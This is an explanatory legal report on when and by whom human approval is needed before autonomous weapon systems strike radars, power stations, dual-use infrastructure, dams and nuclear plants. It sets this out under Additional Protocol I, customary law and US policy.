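# Human approval for autonomous attacks on military, civilian and dual-use objects

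## What has to be approved, and which rules apply

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, allows armed forces to attack military targets but not civilian ones, and people must judge which targets are which. An approval rule for such a weapon specifies which judgements a person must make before it may strike, how soon before the strike they must make them, and how senior that person must be.

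What has to be approved and which rules apply depend largely on the target. Before a machine may strike an air-defence radar in open country, somebody has to be satisfied that the signals come from an enemy military radar and not from an airport, that no civilians are close enough for the blast to reach them, and that neither fact will change before the weapon arrives. A power station connected to both a military air base and a city raises harder questions. Somebody has to establish whether the air base draws on the station today or runs on its own generators, what the attacker would gain from a blackout this week, and which hospitals and water pumps in the city would stop. If the station is nuclear, the attacker must also respect the additional limits on attacking dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, known as special protection. A weapon's sensors can go a long way towards confirming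 the radar, but they cannot measure where a power station's electricity goes or what people do with it.

An object like this station, which serves both military and civilian needs, is called dual-use, but that is not a legal category. In law, every object is either a military objective, which armed forces may attack, or a civilian object, which they may not. The same station can move from one category to the other as the war changes.

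### How an autonomous weapon system selects a target

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, describes how these weapons select and strike targets. Once a person activates the weapon, it needs no further human action. Its sensors measure things such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The system compares those readings with a target profile, a general pattern such as the radar signature or outline of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who activated the weapon has not picked the particular object it will hit, and probably will not know which object that will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

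None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the victim's weight or approach sets them off. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an example, which is closer to the radar in the open country. From the early 1990s, the Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, with the radar's own transmissions triggering the strike.

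The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines autonomous weapons almost as the ICRC does, but it does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities. A claim about all autonomous weapons may therefore be true in the US usage but false in the ICRC's.

Approval concerns the choice of target and the use of force. A remotely piloted drone, unlike an autonomous weapon system, may leave both entirely to its human operator, according to the news outlet Anews. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapon systems excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a human has already chosen. A cruise missile that flies unaided for hours to the coordinates of one chosen power station is therefore not covered.

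Software that only recommends targets, which militaries call a decision support system, also falls outside the definition. It may rank a hundred candidate targets quickly, but a person must still order each strike. The quality of that person's approval depends on what they know and how long they have to look.

The same weapon can be used with or without a human approving each attack, depending on how its users operate it. Just Security reports that Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision on each engagement. In other cases, outsiders cannot tell which mode was used. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible autonomous use of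 the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, where forces used it without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. An approval rule therefore has to govern how a weapon is used, because a list of approved models would not distinguish between modes.

Most current use is against military objects, not objects such as power stations. The ICRC says militaries typically use autonomous weapon systems against missiles, military radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always with an operator watching in real time. Mines are the exception, and the harm they have done to civilians led states to write treaties restricting or banning them. The ICRC also sees pressure to use autonomous weapons against more types of targets and in more places. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian munition from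 February 2025 that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. That description is based on Ukrainian intelligence, which is close to the fighting but also a party to it.

### Advance approval, strike approval and supervision

A human can approve the use of force at two levels of detail. Strike approval authorises one identified strike on one identified object, such as a particular radar at a particular place. Advance approval authorises strikes on a type of target within set limits of area and time, without the human seeing each target. It might cover any radar of a certain model inside a certain valley until six o'clock. With strike approval, a human has picked the target, so the weapon is not working as an autonomous weapon system for that strike. A rule that requires strike approval for power stations therefore bans autonomous strikes on them, even if the rule is not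 called a ban.

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a general class of targets, or even one particular model of tank, does not. A weapon ordered to strike any radar of a given model is therefore autonomous under this policy, and the commander approves its attacks in advance.

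The line between these definitions is still unclear. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that its scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the same area based on the original selection. In mid-2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so these definitions may change.

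Advance approval is demanding because the person who gives it must answer for strikes that have not yet taken shape. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, the main treaty on the subject, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence, so a strike by a purely defensive system counts. States and lawyers disagree over whether an attack with an autonomous weapon system begins at activation or only when something triggers the strike. The ICRC argues that each strike is a separate attack and that each begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a human can assess its legality. On that view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the system stays active, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. A competent staff might manage this for radars in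 an empty valley over two hours, but it is hard to see how anyone could for power stations over a week, because whether each station may lawfully be struck depends on who is using its power that day.

An operator-supervised system, in the American definition, lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it doesn't need the operator's consent to strike. People often call this having a human "on the loop", and reserve "in the loop" for a human who must consent to each engagement. If the operator does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, a supervised strike goes ahead, whereas one that needs strike approval does not. Supervision can still help an attacker meet the legal duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but only if somebody can see the problem in time. It adds a safeguard to an advance approval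 but cannot replace a strike approval.

American doctrine appears to be moving along this scale. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. This passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so it is evidence of where doctrine is heading more than of current practice.

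Approving an autonomous weapon is separate from approving its strikes. Under the 2023 directive, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapon systems before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. The exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by striking materiel targets. A substantial change in the intended targets calls for a new review, so a system approved for use against radars could not be used against power stations without one. These reviews do not assess or authorise strikes on individual radars or power stations.

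### Additional Protocol I and the states it binds

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the fullest statement of the rules that a commander must apply. It entered into force on 7 December 1978 and covers international armed conflicts, chiefly wars between states. It has no provision on autonomous weapons, but its rules on attacks apply whatever weapon is used.

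By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Russia and Ukraine are both parties. The United States and Iran signed in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. American lawyers have continued to discuss ratification. *What is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* (2015), from the American Branch of the International Law Association, grew out of an event titled "Is It Time to Ratify AP I?". In a war among the United States, Israel and Iran, the Protocol would currently bind none of them as a treaty.

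Those three states are still subject to customary international law, the rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. A customary rule exists alongside a treaty rule with the same content and binds states that never joined the treaty. The ICRC has published a study of these rules, and its position paper pairs the Protocol's articles with them one by one. In the study, Rule 7 covers the distinction between civilian and military objects, Rule 8 defines a military objective, Rule 14 covers proportionality, and the rules on the precautions an attacker must take run up to Rule 21. If one accepts the ICRC's reading of custom, non-parties have much the same three basic duties as parties.

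The Protocol's rules do not match those that bind non-parties in every respect. When there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The ICRC frames the general duty more loosely, as an assessment of whether the indications are strong enough to warrant an attack, and cites the presumption as a feature of the Protocol. The special protection of dams and nuclear stations also may not bind non-parties in the same detail. A military that writes one approval rule for a coalition therefore has to know which rules bind each partner.

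### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes to military action and its loss would offer a military advantage at the time.

Even if a target passes that test, proportionality prohibits an attack when the expected incidental harm, meaning civilian death, injury or damage, would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker makes this comparison beforehand, based on what he or she can reasonably foresee, and the result for the same type of target can vary by place and time.

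Precautions are the practical steps that Article 57 requires of an attacker. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the incidental harm would be excessive.

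What that last duty requires depends largely on the word "feasible". One party to the treaty declared that it reads the word in light of the circumstances and of "the information and means available at the time", in a text reproduced in the treaty records of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A commander who can look at live video of a power station can verify more than one who must rely on last month's map, and is therefore held to a higher standard. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon and lets it search for hours has chosen a method that provides less information about each target than strike approval would have allowed. Whether that choice was reasonable is part of the question under Article 57.

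### Judgements without an approval level

All three duties fall on human beings. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC says in its web summary of the position paper that the people using the weapon must comply with the law, since the weapon itself cannot. The treaty does not set an approval level, such as a rank or office, for any kind of object. The same phrase covers the lieutenant who engages a radar and the general or minister who authorises the destruction of a power station. Even Article 56, which gives nuclear power stations special protection, does not specify who must decide that the protection has ceased.

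This silence causes little trouble with the radar, since an officer close to the fighting can usually make the necessary judgements. With the power station, different people hold the necessary knowledge. Intelligence staff may know how much electricity the air base uses, and engineers can estimate how long repairs would take, but the officer who activates the weapon may not be in contact with either group. That officer has the authority to approve the strike but, without consulting them, would lack most of the facts needed to judge it.

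States have so far filled the gap with their own policies, often in general terms. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security reports that the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement varies with the setting. That is a defensible reason to keep a general directive flexible, but an officer cannot use the phrase to determine whether he or she has the authority to approve an attack on a power station. States dispute whether existing law already requires strike approval for some targets, and Anews reported that the 2026 review conference in Geneva left open whether any new rules would be binding. Until these questions are settled, each military has to derive its own approval levels from the judgements the law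 requires for each kind of object.

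## Deciding whether an object is a military objective

An attack on a civilian object is unlawful regardless of how few people it would harm or how senior the approving officer is. Anyone writing or applying an approval rule therefore first has to determine whether the object is a military objective. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, the object must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or partly, must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

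Customary law applies the same definition to states outside the Protocol. A study group of the International Law Association saw no reason to think that those states have more latitude in applying the definition (Gill, Geiß and colleagues, 2017, *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law*).

### Effective contribution and definite advantage

An object contributes effectively to military action when it has a real connection with what the enemy's forces do. According to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, the contribution does not have to be direct or indispensable, and military action includes logistics. A depot that fuels tanks from a hundred kilometres behind the front therefore meets this test, but a factory that might one day supply the army does not, because the link is speculative.

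The drafters chose the word "definite" after considering and rejecting "distinct", "direct", "clear", "immediate", "obvious", "specific" and "substantial", and their rapporteur admitted that he was not very clear why. Lawyers now take a definite advantage to mean one that is concrete and perceptible rather than hypothetical. The advantage must also be military, such as ground gained or enemy forces weakened. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims arising from the war between those two countries, blurred this limit when it wrote that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a conflict. Gill and colleagues reject that reasoning because it would let a purely political gain count as a military one. Their argument is stronger, because the Commission's reasoning would also find a military advantage in bombing a city until its government negotiates.

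An object that meets one condition usually meets the other. Yoram Dinstein, a leading writer on the law of war, held that the advantage follows almost automatically from the contribution. The study group disagreed, though some members thought he might be right about objects such as weapons. Its counterexample is an internet router that carries military traffic. The router contributes to military action, but destroying it may gain the attacker nothing because the network would immediately reroute the data. An attack can also help the attacker when the object contributes nothing to military action. For example, bombing a block of flats might draw enemy soldiers away from the front to dig out survivors, but the flats would still be a civilian object.

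Both conditions depend on the facts at the time of the attack. An object can become a military objective and revert to civilian status within a day, and a finding about one object does not carry over to the next. According to Just Security, Ukraine cannot decide that Russia's energy sector is a military objective and then strike any part of it. It has to show that each refinery it attacks qualifies. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon system has to make that judgement in advance, and the difficulty depends mostly on which of the four grounds in Article 52(2) applies to the object.

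### Nature, location, purpose and use

A tank contributes to military action by its nature, meaning its intrinsic character. Once an observer or a sensor has identified an object as an enemy tank, no further evidence of that contribution is needed, whether the tank is firing or parked in a shed. The ICRC puts military radars, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships in the same class, and adds that they are far easier to tell from civilian objects than other targets are. For instance, a military submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's.

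An object that is a military objective by nature rarely loses that status, but it can. The study group gives the example of a deserted barracks that now houses refugees. The military advantage of destroying an object can also disappear while the object looks much the same. Destroying a burnt-out tank gains nothing, though its outline may still fit the target profile.

Lawyers have argued over how many objects are military objectives by nature because that status is so durable. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, by a group of experts convened at Harvard University, listed factories, railways, bridges, energy plants and oil depots as objects that could become military objectives by nature in some circumstances. The ICRC objected that an inherent attribute cannot be temporary, and the study group unanimously agreed. Dinstein went further than the Harvard experts. Articles of War's *Ukraine’s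 Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) recounts that he thought oil so vital to modern warfare that refineries, crude oil fields and pipelines are all military objectives by nature. His view would allow a commander to put every enemy refinery on a standing target list. The prevailing view is that a refinery qualifies only through its use or purpose, so somebody has to check each one against current facts.

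A mountain pass has no military character, but it becomes a military objective by location if one side must seize it or must stop the other from doing so. Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and several other states declared on ratifying the Protocol that a specific area of land can be a military objective for such reasons. The declarations do not make everything in the area a target, so a village beside the road through the pass keeps its protection. The evidence that the pass is an objective comes from maps, the road network and what is known of both sides' plans. The pass remains an objective only while the operation that makes it important continues, and it loses that status if the front moves on or engineers open another road. A sensor could not detect either event by measuring the pass itself.

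An office block that the enemy intends to turn into a barracks can be a military objective by purpose, meaning intended future use, before any soldier moves in. Almost any building could house troops, so evidence that a building is suitable is not enough. Gill and colleagues require clear indications that the enemy will use this particular building, based on information objective enough for a reasonable commander to rely on. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. An enemy decision to take over the building would meet it, even if the enemy had not yet acted on that decision.

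The study group applies this to the Falklands war of 1982, when an Order in Council allowed the British government to requisition merchant ships. That general power did not make the merchant fleet a military objective. An attacker would have needed to know which ships the government was going to take.

US Navy guidance, quoted in an Articles of War piece on Russian oil, is looser. Under it, the runways of a civilian airport could qualify by purpose once those at military air bases are out of action, and bridges could qualify because of attacks on other bridges. Casey Biggerstaff of the US Military Academy, who wrote the piece, similarly reasons that the case for striking Russia's remaining refineries grows stronger as Ukraine destroys the ones that supply the army. An attacker can then use its own strikes as evidence against the next target. The inference is sound when the enemy must cross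 a river and has one bridge left, but much weaker when it has ten. The attacker also needs to recheck the inference often, because the enemy can abandon a plan without any visible sign.

An object can be a military objective because of its use for only a short time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army takes over to carry soldiers to the front. It is a military objective only while the army is using it that way. Establishing this requires a current observation, or equally recent intelligence, that this particular truck is carrying soldiers, and that evidence may be out of date within the hour. The vehicle's shape is very weak evidence, so an autonomous weapon set to strike the type of utility truck that enemy soldiers have adopted could easily strike civilians fleeing in the same model.

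Soldiers must also be using the object itself. Articles of War's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021) explains that soldiers who happen to be inside a shop do not make it a military objective, although they remain lawful targets. If they store ammunition there or fire from its windows, the shop may qualify.

Whether an object is a military objective can depend on facts that are invisible from the air. In two strikes in July 2026, Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses belonging to Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. According to Just Security, a warehouse that regularly passed components to military users was contributing to military action through its use. If it stocked ordinary electronics that could go into a drone, but the military had neither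 bought them nor otherwise secured them for production, it was still civilian. A drone's camera would record the same roof in both cases. An attacker would also have to assess each warehouse separately, using records of orders and deliveries or information from somebody who knew about them.

The four routes therefore differ greatly in how well they suit a machine that works from target profiles. For this reason, the ICRC has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

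### Dual-use objects and their separable parts

Many objects that qualify as military objectives because of their use still serve civilians. A dual-use object is a military objective if it meets the two conditions and a civilian object otherwise. No minimum share of military use is required, so a power plant that supplies a command post can qualify even if civilians consume nearly all of its output.

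Public arguments about such objects often wrongly assume either that any facility civilians depend on is immune from attack or that any military connection is enough to make it a lawful target. During the 2026 war with Iran, the US ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, said that infrastructure "commingled" with military activity and used to move military hardware was "absolutely a legitimate target". Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* calls this only partly correct. Moving hardware across a bridge may establish the bridge's contribution to military action, but the attacker still has to show that attacking it offers a definite military advantage, and then has to satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions.

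It can also be hard to say what "the object" is. Each structure on a site counts separately, so a school with four buildings is four objects. If an army keeps its fuel in two tanks of a twenty-tank depot, only those two can be military objectives, and the attacker must treat damage to the other eighteen as incidental harm. Two buildings connected by a covered walkway normally remain separate objects. The study group concedes that some cases are borderline, such as whether a minaret is distinct from the rest of its mosque, and recommends drawing the boundary as narrowly as reasonably possible.

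There is more disagreement about a single building in mixed use. On 15 May 2021, Israeli forces destroyed the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza, a 12-storey building that contained flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, after giving the occupants an hour's warning. Israel said that Hamas used several floors for military purposes and that it could not destroy those floors alone. Most of the study group held that military use of a single flat can make a whole building a military objective. A minority would limit that status to the part in military use if the attacker can identify that part and strike it alone. Articles of War argued for the minority view six weeks after the attack, but acknowledged that no state was known to have adopted it.

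Whether the rest of the building counts as a civilian loss is also in dispute. According to the same article, the United States, Israel and Denmark treat the building as one military objective, so the law does not require the attacker to weigh the loss of the flats. Israel and Denmark are more restrictive as a matter of policy. Danish forces, for example, count the civilian share where it is of particular and direct importance to protected people. The ICRC agrees that the whole building is a military objective but would still weigh the damage to its civilian parts, because otherwise a minor military use could mean that the loss of an important civilian facility is not weighed at all. Most of the study group took the same position. The wording of the proportionality rule makes this position difficult to support, because the rule covers damage to "civilian objects" and, on the ICRC's own analysis,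 the building is not one. On every view, people inside the building keep their protection.

Classifying parts of the building separately would remove the textual problem, because the untouched flats would remain civilian objects. But it would make an object's legal status depend on the attacker's technology. The study group objected that technologically advanced forces would then operate under stricter rules than their enemies. Supporters reply that capability already affects what the law requires, for instance when deciding whether a weapon is accurate enough to use near civilians. State practice does not settle the point. An approval rule can avoid most of the dispute by following the strictest view. The officer would then approve a strike on a specified part of the building, where possible, and count damage to the rest as incidental harm.

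The requirement of military advantage limits which network components qualify as military objectives. Almost every component of the internet may carry some military data and so might seem to qualify by use, but a network with many alternative paths can lose one component without any military effect. The exceptions are components that the network cannot bypass, such as those in a closed company system that also serves the army.

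The same reasoning applies to roads and rail. If the enemy can choose among three parallel bridges, destroying all three may achieve a great deal even if destroying one would achieve little. German and British military manuals let the attacker assess the advantage from the attack as a whole, which Gill and colleagues take to mean a finite operation and not the entire war. Each bridge must still contribute to military action. If the advantage depends on destroying all three, an autonomous weapon that finds and destroys only one gains little military advantage. Whoever approves such an attack would need to allow the first strike only if there is a good prospect of completing the others.

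### The presumption in cases of doubt

Evidence of how an object is used is often incomplete when someone has to decide whether it is a military objective. In cases of doubt, Article 52(3) of the Protocol requires attackers to presume that normally civilian objects, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not contributing to military action. The presumption does not cover military equipment such as tanks. It also applies only to the object's contribution, so an attacker who establishes that a school is being used for military action must still show that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

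The amount of doubt that triggers the presumption is unsettled. Michael Meier, the senior civilian adviser on the law of war to the US Army's top lawyer, wrote in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that no serious commentator thinks the slightest doubt is enough. The study group concludes that an attacker who is in doubt must obtain more information before attacking.

For years, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The 2016 version of its Law of War Manual, which Meier quotes, said that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". It added that no rule prevented commanders from acting on the information available to them in doubtful cases. The manual argued that a presumption might require more certainty than war allows, and might encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians to benefit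 from it. Several prominent American scholars called this position a clear error of law.

The Department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, agreed at a congressional hearing in March 2022 to review the passage, and the Department published a new text in July 2023. Under the new text, commanders "must presume" that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders start from this presumption when making a good-faith judgement, and they cannot set it aside on speculation alone. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that the revision also added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets.

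Suppose a commander has a single week-old report of soldiers sleeping in a school. Under the 2016 text, the commander did not have to presume that the school was civilian, but still had to act in good faith and take feasible precautions. Under the 2023 text, the commander must presume that the school is civilian unless the report, judged in good faith, is enough to show otherwise. The manual does not specify how strong the information must be. A party to the Protocol might well conclude that one old report leaves the school's status in doubt and the school therefore protected, while an American commander has somewhat more room to decide that the report is enough.

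Opinions differ on how much the revision changed. Meier sees it as a correction that brought the manual into line with existing American practice, and points to an Army field manual that already told soldiers to treat objects as civilian when in doubt. The United States had also accepted an identically worded presumption in a treaty on mines. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the change a well-intended mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, considers the changes significant but confusing to implement.

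A presumption that information can overturn also depends on the people who gather and check that information. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians had cut most of its staff and scrapped a records database, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, July 2026).

An autonomous weapon's sensors cannot resolve this kind of doubt. Software might classify a vehicle as a certain model of truck with 95 per cent confidence, but that figure does not indicate who is riding in it. A person has to settle that question before activating the weapon, or leave the truck out of the target profile.

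### Oil revenue and other "war-sustaining" objects

The widest disagreement over Article 52(2) is about objects that help the enemy by earning money. The United States reads "military action" to include the enemy's war-sustaining capability as well as its war-fighting capability. The phrase "war-sustaining" appeared first in a US Navy handbook and then in the Law of War Manual. According to *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026), neither Trump administration changed the manual's definition of a military objective.

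In an interview with NYU Law, the legal scholar Ryan Goodman distinguished war-fighting from war-sustaining resources by the length of the causal chain. Oil that fuels military vehicles is a war-fighting resource. Oil that the enemy sells is one step further away, because the enemy must then spend the proceeds on its armed activities. The leading modern example of attacks on war-sustaining resources is the American-led campaign against the Islamic State group's oil trade. In *The Obama Administration and Targeting “War-Sustaining” Objects in Noninternational Armed Conflict*, Goodman (2017) defended such targeting, drawing on precedents from the United States and other countries.

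Most states and commentators reject the American reading. They object mainly that almost any productive activity could count as sustaining a war, since even a farm or a shoe factory pays taxes that fund soldiers. They add that the military advantage is rarely definite, because the effect of losing an oil terminal depends on world prices, budget decisions and what the government chooses to cut. Gill and colleagues conclude that the American position has no basis in current law. They also find American practice inconsistent. During the Iran-Iraq war, the United States condemned attacks on neutral tankers carrying oil out of the Gulf, although both sides could have argued that they were cutting off the other's war revenue. They consider a blockade the lawful way to attack an enemy's war economy.

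In his article on Ukraine's oil strikes, Biggerstaff defends a more careful version of the American position. He accepts that earning revenue does not by itself make an object a military objective. He quotes a former Pentagon general counsel, who said that each extra link in the causal chain generally makes the advantage less certain and less likely to be definite. But he argues that an attacker may sometimes be able to trace revenue from a particular facility to military operations, and that a rule excluding this possibility would give exports a special protection that no treaty provides.

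This version answers the objection that the whole economy becomes a target, but it requires a very demanding standard of proof. Biggerstaff cites the head of Ukraine's security service, who said that oil extraction and refining make up around 90 per cent of Russia's defence budget. The figure comes from a party to the war, and even if it is accurate, it shows that the budget depends on oil, not that the income from one terminal pays for identifiable operations. Governments pool their revenue, so if one terminal closes they can protect military spending and cut something else. Biggerstaff finds that, on the public evidence, any strikes aimed purely at revenue are too close to call. The majority reading also fits the words "military action" more naturally and has much wider support among states.

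For many targets, the two readings give the same answer. Ukraine struck the Moscow Refinery twice in June 2026 and told the UN Security Council that the refinery produced fuel for Russian tanks, combat aircraft and missile carriers. If so, it qualifies on either reading, regardless of the money it earns. The American reading could add export terminals, pipelines that carry only oil for sale, stores of cash, and tanker trucks. Just Security concluded that trucks carrying the Islamic State group's oil were lawful targets only if one accepts the war-sustaining argument. *Deadly Ambiguity*, a critical study, warns that the category could extend to oil fields, economic infrastructure and agricultural facilities. American officials would reply that they judge each object on its own facts, but this limits the list only to the extent that they require evidence for each object.

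Kharg Island, the centre of Iran's oil exports, would fall on the disputed part of such a list. PBS News' *Kharg Island is key to Iran's oil exports* reports that American strikes in March 2026 hit the island's military assets but did not target its oil infrastructure. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the military assets, and later warned that he might reconsider sparing the oil infrastructure. On the majority reading, the export terminal would be a lawful target only if it also served Iran's forces, for example by fuelling them. On the American reading, the attacker could instead try to justify a strike by tracing the terminal's revenue to military operations. An ally that follows the majority reading could not approve a strike based on revenue alone, so a coalition's target list needs to record why each object qualifies as well as what it is.

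## Checking for special protection: dams, dykes and nuclear power stations

After establishing that an object is a military objective, an attacker can usually compare the military advantage with the incidental harm. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I requires another check first for dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations. It prohibits attacks on them, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release "dangerous forces" (the water behind a dam or dyke, or the radioactive material in a nuclear station) and so cause severe losses among civilians. The same limit covers other military objectives at or near these sites, such as a tank parked on a dam.

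Military advantage plays no part in this check. A larger advantage can justify more civilian harm under the proportionality rule, but not under Article 56. Unless one of the article's narrow exceptions applies, a commander who expects to win a battle by breaching a dam has no more right to breach it than one who expects to gain a day.

### The sites that Article 56 covers

Michael Schmitt, a law of war scholar at the US Military Academy, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Dams* (2022) that the drafters of Article 56 deliberately limited the list to three kinds of site. Several states tried and failed to add others, such as oil storage facilities. Article 56 therefore does not cover gas and coal power stations, refineries or chemical works, even where a strike could send a toxic cloud over a town. The ordinary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still protect the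 people living nearby. In *Dangerous forces* (2022), ICRC legal advisers Zeith and Giorgou note that the ICRC recommends treating chemical plants and refineries in the same way as the listed sites, but states have not made this law.

The phrase "nuclear electrical generating stations" also leaves out research reactors and many stores of spent fuel. Janakan Muthukumar, in Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026), argues that the law should protect sites according to their hazard instead of their label. He ranks operating power stations highest, along with pools of hot, densely packed spent fuel, which can become extremely dangerous if they lose their water. Many research reactors hold much less radioactive material, and dry storage casks are less likely to spread it widely. He wants states to adopt a strong presumption against attacking the most hazardous sites. This is a strained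 reading of Article 56, but a military could adopt it as policy now, and an approval rule based on hazard would avoid some odd results.

A Yale Law School report applied Article 56 to Russia's 2022 seizure of Chernobyl, although the plant's last reactor stopped producing electricity in 2000 and a strict reader could say that it is no longer a generating station. The report pointed to the more than 2.4 million kilograms of spent fuel at the site and concluded that the attack was unlawful because a release of radiation was objectively foreseeable.

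### Whether an attack could release water or radiation

The prohibition applies if an attack "may cause" a release, even if the attacker does not expect one. Zeith and Giorgou conclude that the attacker must establish that there is no such risk, and must not attack if it cannot. Schmitt agrees that the standard is stricter than the proportionality standard, which covers harm that "may be expected", but he thinks counting every possibility would be too broad. He relies on a commentary by people who took part in the negotiations. They write that the drafters chose "may" over "is likely" to cover every objectively foreseeable release, including those that are not probable.

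The two readings lead to different results when the attacker knows little about the site. Suppose a commander wants to hit an ammunition truck 400 metres from a reactor and has no information about the station's backup generators. The ICRC lawyers' reading requires the commander to find out more or leave the truck alone. Under Schmitt's, the commander might argue that nothing known at the time made a release foreseeable, although the duty to verify targets limits how far the commander can rely on ignorance. An approval rule should follow the stricter reading, if only because an error could do so much harm.

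Shelling can cause a release of radiation without hitting a reactor, by cutting off the electricity or water that a station needs for cooling, or by killing or exhausting the staff who run it. Zeith and Giorgou therefore list much more than the accuracy of the weapon for the attacker to consider, including the physical state of the plant, whether its safety systems work, whether it has enough qualified operators and whether it has a secure external power supply. The distance to inhabited areas, the number of people living there and the terrain affect how severe the losses could be. Most of these facts can change during a week of fighting.

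Schmitt reads "severe losses" as covering only people, and only those harmed by the release itself, so a flood that would ruin thousands of empty houses does not trigger Article 56. Neither does an attack with anti-personnel weapons that kills many civilians standing on a dam without breaching it. The ordinary rules govern both cases. The treaty sets no number for "severe". British raids on the Möhne and Eder dams in the Second World War killed 1,300 people, which clearly meets the test, while destroying a remote dam with nobody downstream does not. Radiation losses are harder to count because many victims fall ill months or years later. Zeith and Giorgou would include these later deaths, along with deaths from contaminated food and water, since scientists can foresee them.

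### When the protection ceases

A nuclear station loses its special protection only when the electricity it supplies gives military operations "regular, significant and direct support" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A dam or dyke loses protection under the same conditions, but only if it is also being used for something other than its normal function. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol gives the example of a road along the top of a dam that becomes an essential route for troops. Since the Protocol does not define a dam's normal function, lawyers can disagree about whether a hydroelectric dam loses protection when its only military use is the electricity it generates.

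Zeith and Giorgou stress that this threshold is much higher than the one for a military objective. "Regular" excludes accidental or sporadic support. "Significant" means sizeable, with a real effect on the operation. "Direct" means that the link between the electricity and the operation is close and immediate. Most nuclear stations fall outside the exception because their support is not direct. Feeding a shared grid that the army also uses is not direct support, and neither is powering an arms factory. The station that supplies an air base through the national grid may therefore be a military objective under Article 52 and still keep its special protection under Article 56.

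The exception for nuclear stations also depends on the electric power they supply. In July 2026, according to a headline in UNN's *An employee of the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant was killed*, Ukraine's military intelligence agency accused Russia of turning the Zaporizhzhia station into a military base. Even if this is true, troops and vehicles on the grounds do not remove the station's own protection. Article 56 covers them separately, as military objectives at the site, and they lose their protection only under the same strict test of regular, significant and direct support.

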